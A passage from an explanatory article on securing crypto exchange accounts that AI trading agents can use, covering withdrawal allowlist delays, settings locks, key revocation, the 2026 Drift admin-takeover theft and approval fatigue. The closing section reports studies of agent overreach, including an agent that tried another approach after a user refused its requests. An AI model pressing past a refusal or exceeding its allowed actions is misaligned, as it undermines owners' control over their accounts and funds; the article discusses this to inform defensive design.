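Binance's hold has a serious gap, because a customer who switches off only the hold can immediately use every address on the allowlist, including new ones. A thief who could change that setting could therefore add an address and use it the same day. Binance does suspend withdrawals for the chosen period if the customer switches off the whole allowlist while the hold is on. *How to Disable the Whitelist*, a help page from another platform, shows a similar weakness. New addresses there take 24 hours to become usable, but customers can switch off the list by entering codes from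 their email, text messages and an authenticator app, and the instructions don't mention a wait.

Coinbase Exchange had a shorter gap, which lasted for the first eight hours after a customer switched on the list of approved addresses. During that time, new addresses worked immediately and the customer could switch the list off without delay. It was safer to wait until the eight hours had passed before connecting an agent to the account.

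A good rule delays changes that weaken security but applies stricter settings immediately. In 2024, Coinbase International Exchange took 24 hours to turn off its list of approved addresses but turned it on immediately, according to Coinbase's *How to turn on/off address whitelisting*. Bitfinex stops withdrawals in every currency for five days if a customer changes an existing list or turns withdrawals back on for a currency. Turning off withdrawals for a currency causes no hold.

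Coinbase's *Vaults* describes a newer setting, transfer protection, that can require a delay, several approvers or both before money leaves an account. Customers can change it at any time, "subject to existing settings". A thief would presumably have to wait 48 hours to remove a 48-hour delay.

### An address the owner did not add

Suppose an owner has $20,000 at an exchange, and a thief gets into the account through the owner's computer. At 2 a.m. on Sunday, the thief adds their own address to the allowlist. The owner wakes up at 8 a.m. and reads their messages.

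| | Owner gets no notice | Exchange sends a notice at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **No delay** | The thief withdraws the $20,000 within minutes. The owner finds out when they next look at the balance. | The thief withdraws the $20,000 within minutes. The owner finds out at 8 a.m. and can only report it. |
| **24-hour delay** | The thief withdraws the $20,000 at 2 a.m. on Monday, unless the owner happens to look at the list first. | The owner finds out at 8 a.m. on Sunday and has 18 hours to delete the address and lock the account. |

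Only a delay combined with a notice reliably gives the owner time to save the money. The owner then has to delete the address and remove the thief's access by locking the account, changing the password and cancelling any API keys the thief might have copied or created. Otherwise, the thief could add the address again.

An exchange may approve a new withdrawal address without a delay. According to Kraken's *Adding and confirming a new cryptocurrency withdrawal address*, Kraken automatically approves an address added from a trusted device. For any other device, it emails the customer a confirmation link and a link to lock the account. A thief using the owner's computer might therefore face no confirmation step.

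While Kraken's optional Global Settings Lock is on, nobody can add a withdrawal address or bank account, create or change an API key, or change the email address or second login factor. Kraken's *What is the Global Settings Lock (GSL)?* doesn't list trading among the blocked actions, so an agent should be able to keep trading with its existing key. Removing the lock takes between 24 hours and 30 days, depending on what the owner chose, and Kraken emails the owner as soon as somebody asks to remove it. In Kraken's example, the owner chose seven days, so they have a week to log in, restore the lock and contact support.

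The delay should be longer than the owner ever goes without checking messages. A 24-hour delay would not help someone on a three-day hike. The notice should also go somewhere the thief cannot reach, because a thief who can read the owner's email could delete a notice sent there.

A delay on withdrawals doesn't stop trading, so the thief could still drain the account in the 18 hours before the owner's deadline by trading against it at bad prices. The owner should lock the account immediately.

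### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten or stolen key works. On Hyperliquid, an agent's approval lasts 90 days by default and 180 at most, according to nktkas' *Agent wallets and vaults*, the manual for a programming library. Circle ends an agent wallet's session after 28 days. These limits protect an owner who stopped using an agent last year and never disconnected it, but they do little against a thief who acts within minutes of copying the key.

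For that, the owner needs to revoke the key at once. On Hyperliquid, the owner can revoke it by approving a new agent under the same name, which removes the old one. Hyperliquid strongly advises against reusing the old agent's address, because it may delete its record of the one-time numbers a removed agent used, and somebody could then resubmit that agent's earlier orders.

Owners can also think they have revoked an agent's access when they haven't. Coinbase warns that clearing a chat or deleting the agent's instructions from a computer leaves the connection in place. The owner has to remove the connection in the account's security settings or, for an agent that runs from the command line, delete its API key.

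Revoking an agent's access stops new requests but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent has opened a futures position with ten times leverage, the owner still holds it and can lose money on it. The owner should therefore check for open positions and unfilled orders after disconnecting the agent.

### Others who can change the rules

The venue's staff, a contract's administrators or a signing service might be able to change the rules even if neither the agent nor a thief can.

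Venue staff can often change settings for customers. At Gemini, institutional customers must ask customer support to switch off the seven-day wait. An agent that can use the customer's account therefore can't change the setting itself, but a thief might impersonate the customer or bribe an employee. Kraken's settings lock avoids this risk because staff cannot speed up the unlocking, according to Kraken's *Setting up the Global Settings Lock (GSL)*.

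A signing service can limit its own power by splitting the key, as Cobo does. Circle uses two shares, both needed to sign, and says it cannot move funds without the owner's authorisation. The owner still has to trust Circle to enforce the spending rules and to check that authorisations come from the owner.

Contract administrators can have powers that customers' settings don't restrict, as users of Drift learned in 2026. Drift was the largest perpetual futures exchange on the Solana blockchain. Its five-member Security Council could change the exchange's rules, including its withdrawal limits.

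The attackers tricked two of the five council members into signing transactions in advance. Signatures on Solana normally expire quickly, but these used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. On March 27, Drift replaced a council member, which cancelled the signatures collected so far. Within three days, however, the attackers had tricked enough members of the new council, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). The new council needed only two signatures to make a change, and changes took effect immediately. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* blames the theft partly on Drift's removal of the delay that would have let somebody intervene.

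On April 1, the attackers submitted the signed transactions and became Drift's administrators. They then made three changes:

1. They told Drift to accept a token they had created as security for loans.
2. They switched the token's price to a source they controlled and inflated it.
3. They raised the withdrawal limits.

The attackers deposited a nearly worthless token, borrowed real assets against it, and withdrew those assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes. BlockSec puts the loss at $285.3 million, close to the figure in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026).

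BlockSec found that nobody had stolen the council members' keys. A trade-only key would not have protected a customer, because the attackers took the money from Drift's shared pools without using any customer's credential. An owner choosing a blockchain exchange should therefore find out how many people can change its contracts and how long a change takes to come into force. A delay of a day or two would have given Drift's team or its customers time to notice the new administrator before the limits changed, if anyone was watching.

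### The cost of strict rules

Delays also affect honest owners, especially in an emergency. If an exchange seems about to fail and the owner has lost access to the wallet at their only approved address, they could lose all the funds in the account during a seven-day wait to approve a new one. Changing a password after a suspected theft can also delay withdrawals. Binance suspends them for 24 to 48 hours after a password change, and customers cannot end the suspension early (Binance, 2020).

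At Bitfinex, somebody with enough access to edit the allowlist could deliberately trigger the five-day hold, which would prevent both them and the owner from withdrawing. Small inconveniences are much more common. The Giving Block's *Understanding Allowlists, Approved Addresses, Address Whitelists and Security Holds*, for example, warns people to allow for these waits when planning last-minute year-end donations.

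Owners can avoid most of the problem by approving their own second wallet in advance and storing its key separately. Kraken also offers a Master Key that removes the settings lock immediately. Kraken warns that this increases the risk if someone steals the Master Key, so the owner should not keep it on the computer that runs the agent.

Strict rules also lead owners to approve requests without reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also used it to justify asking users less often.

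An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives better evidence because it counted only requests for actions beyond what the agent should have done. Participants in the standard approval group approved 96 of 238 such requests, or 40 percent. If owners approved bad new withdrawal addresses at the same rate, an approval step alone would stop only about three in five of them.

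Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result suggests that owners may allow too much when they set an agent's permissions, as well as when they answer its requests.

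*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Adding a withdrawal address is hard to reverse, unlike most small purchases of ether. One participant had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the participant could not tell whether it still respected the refusal. A venue should therefore treat a refused change as closed until the owner reopens it, so an agent cannot keep asking until the owner gives in.
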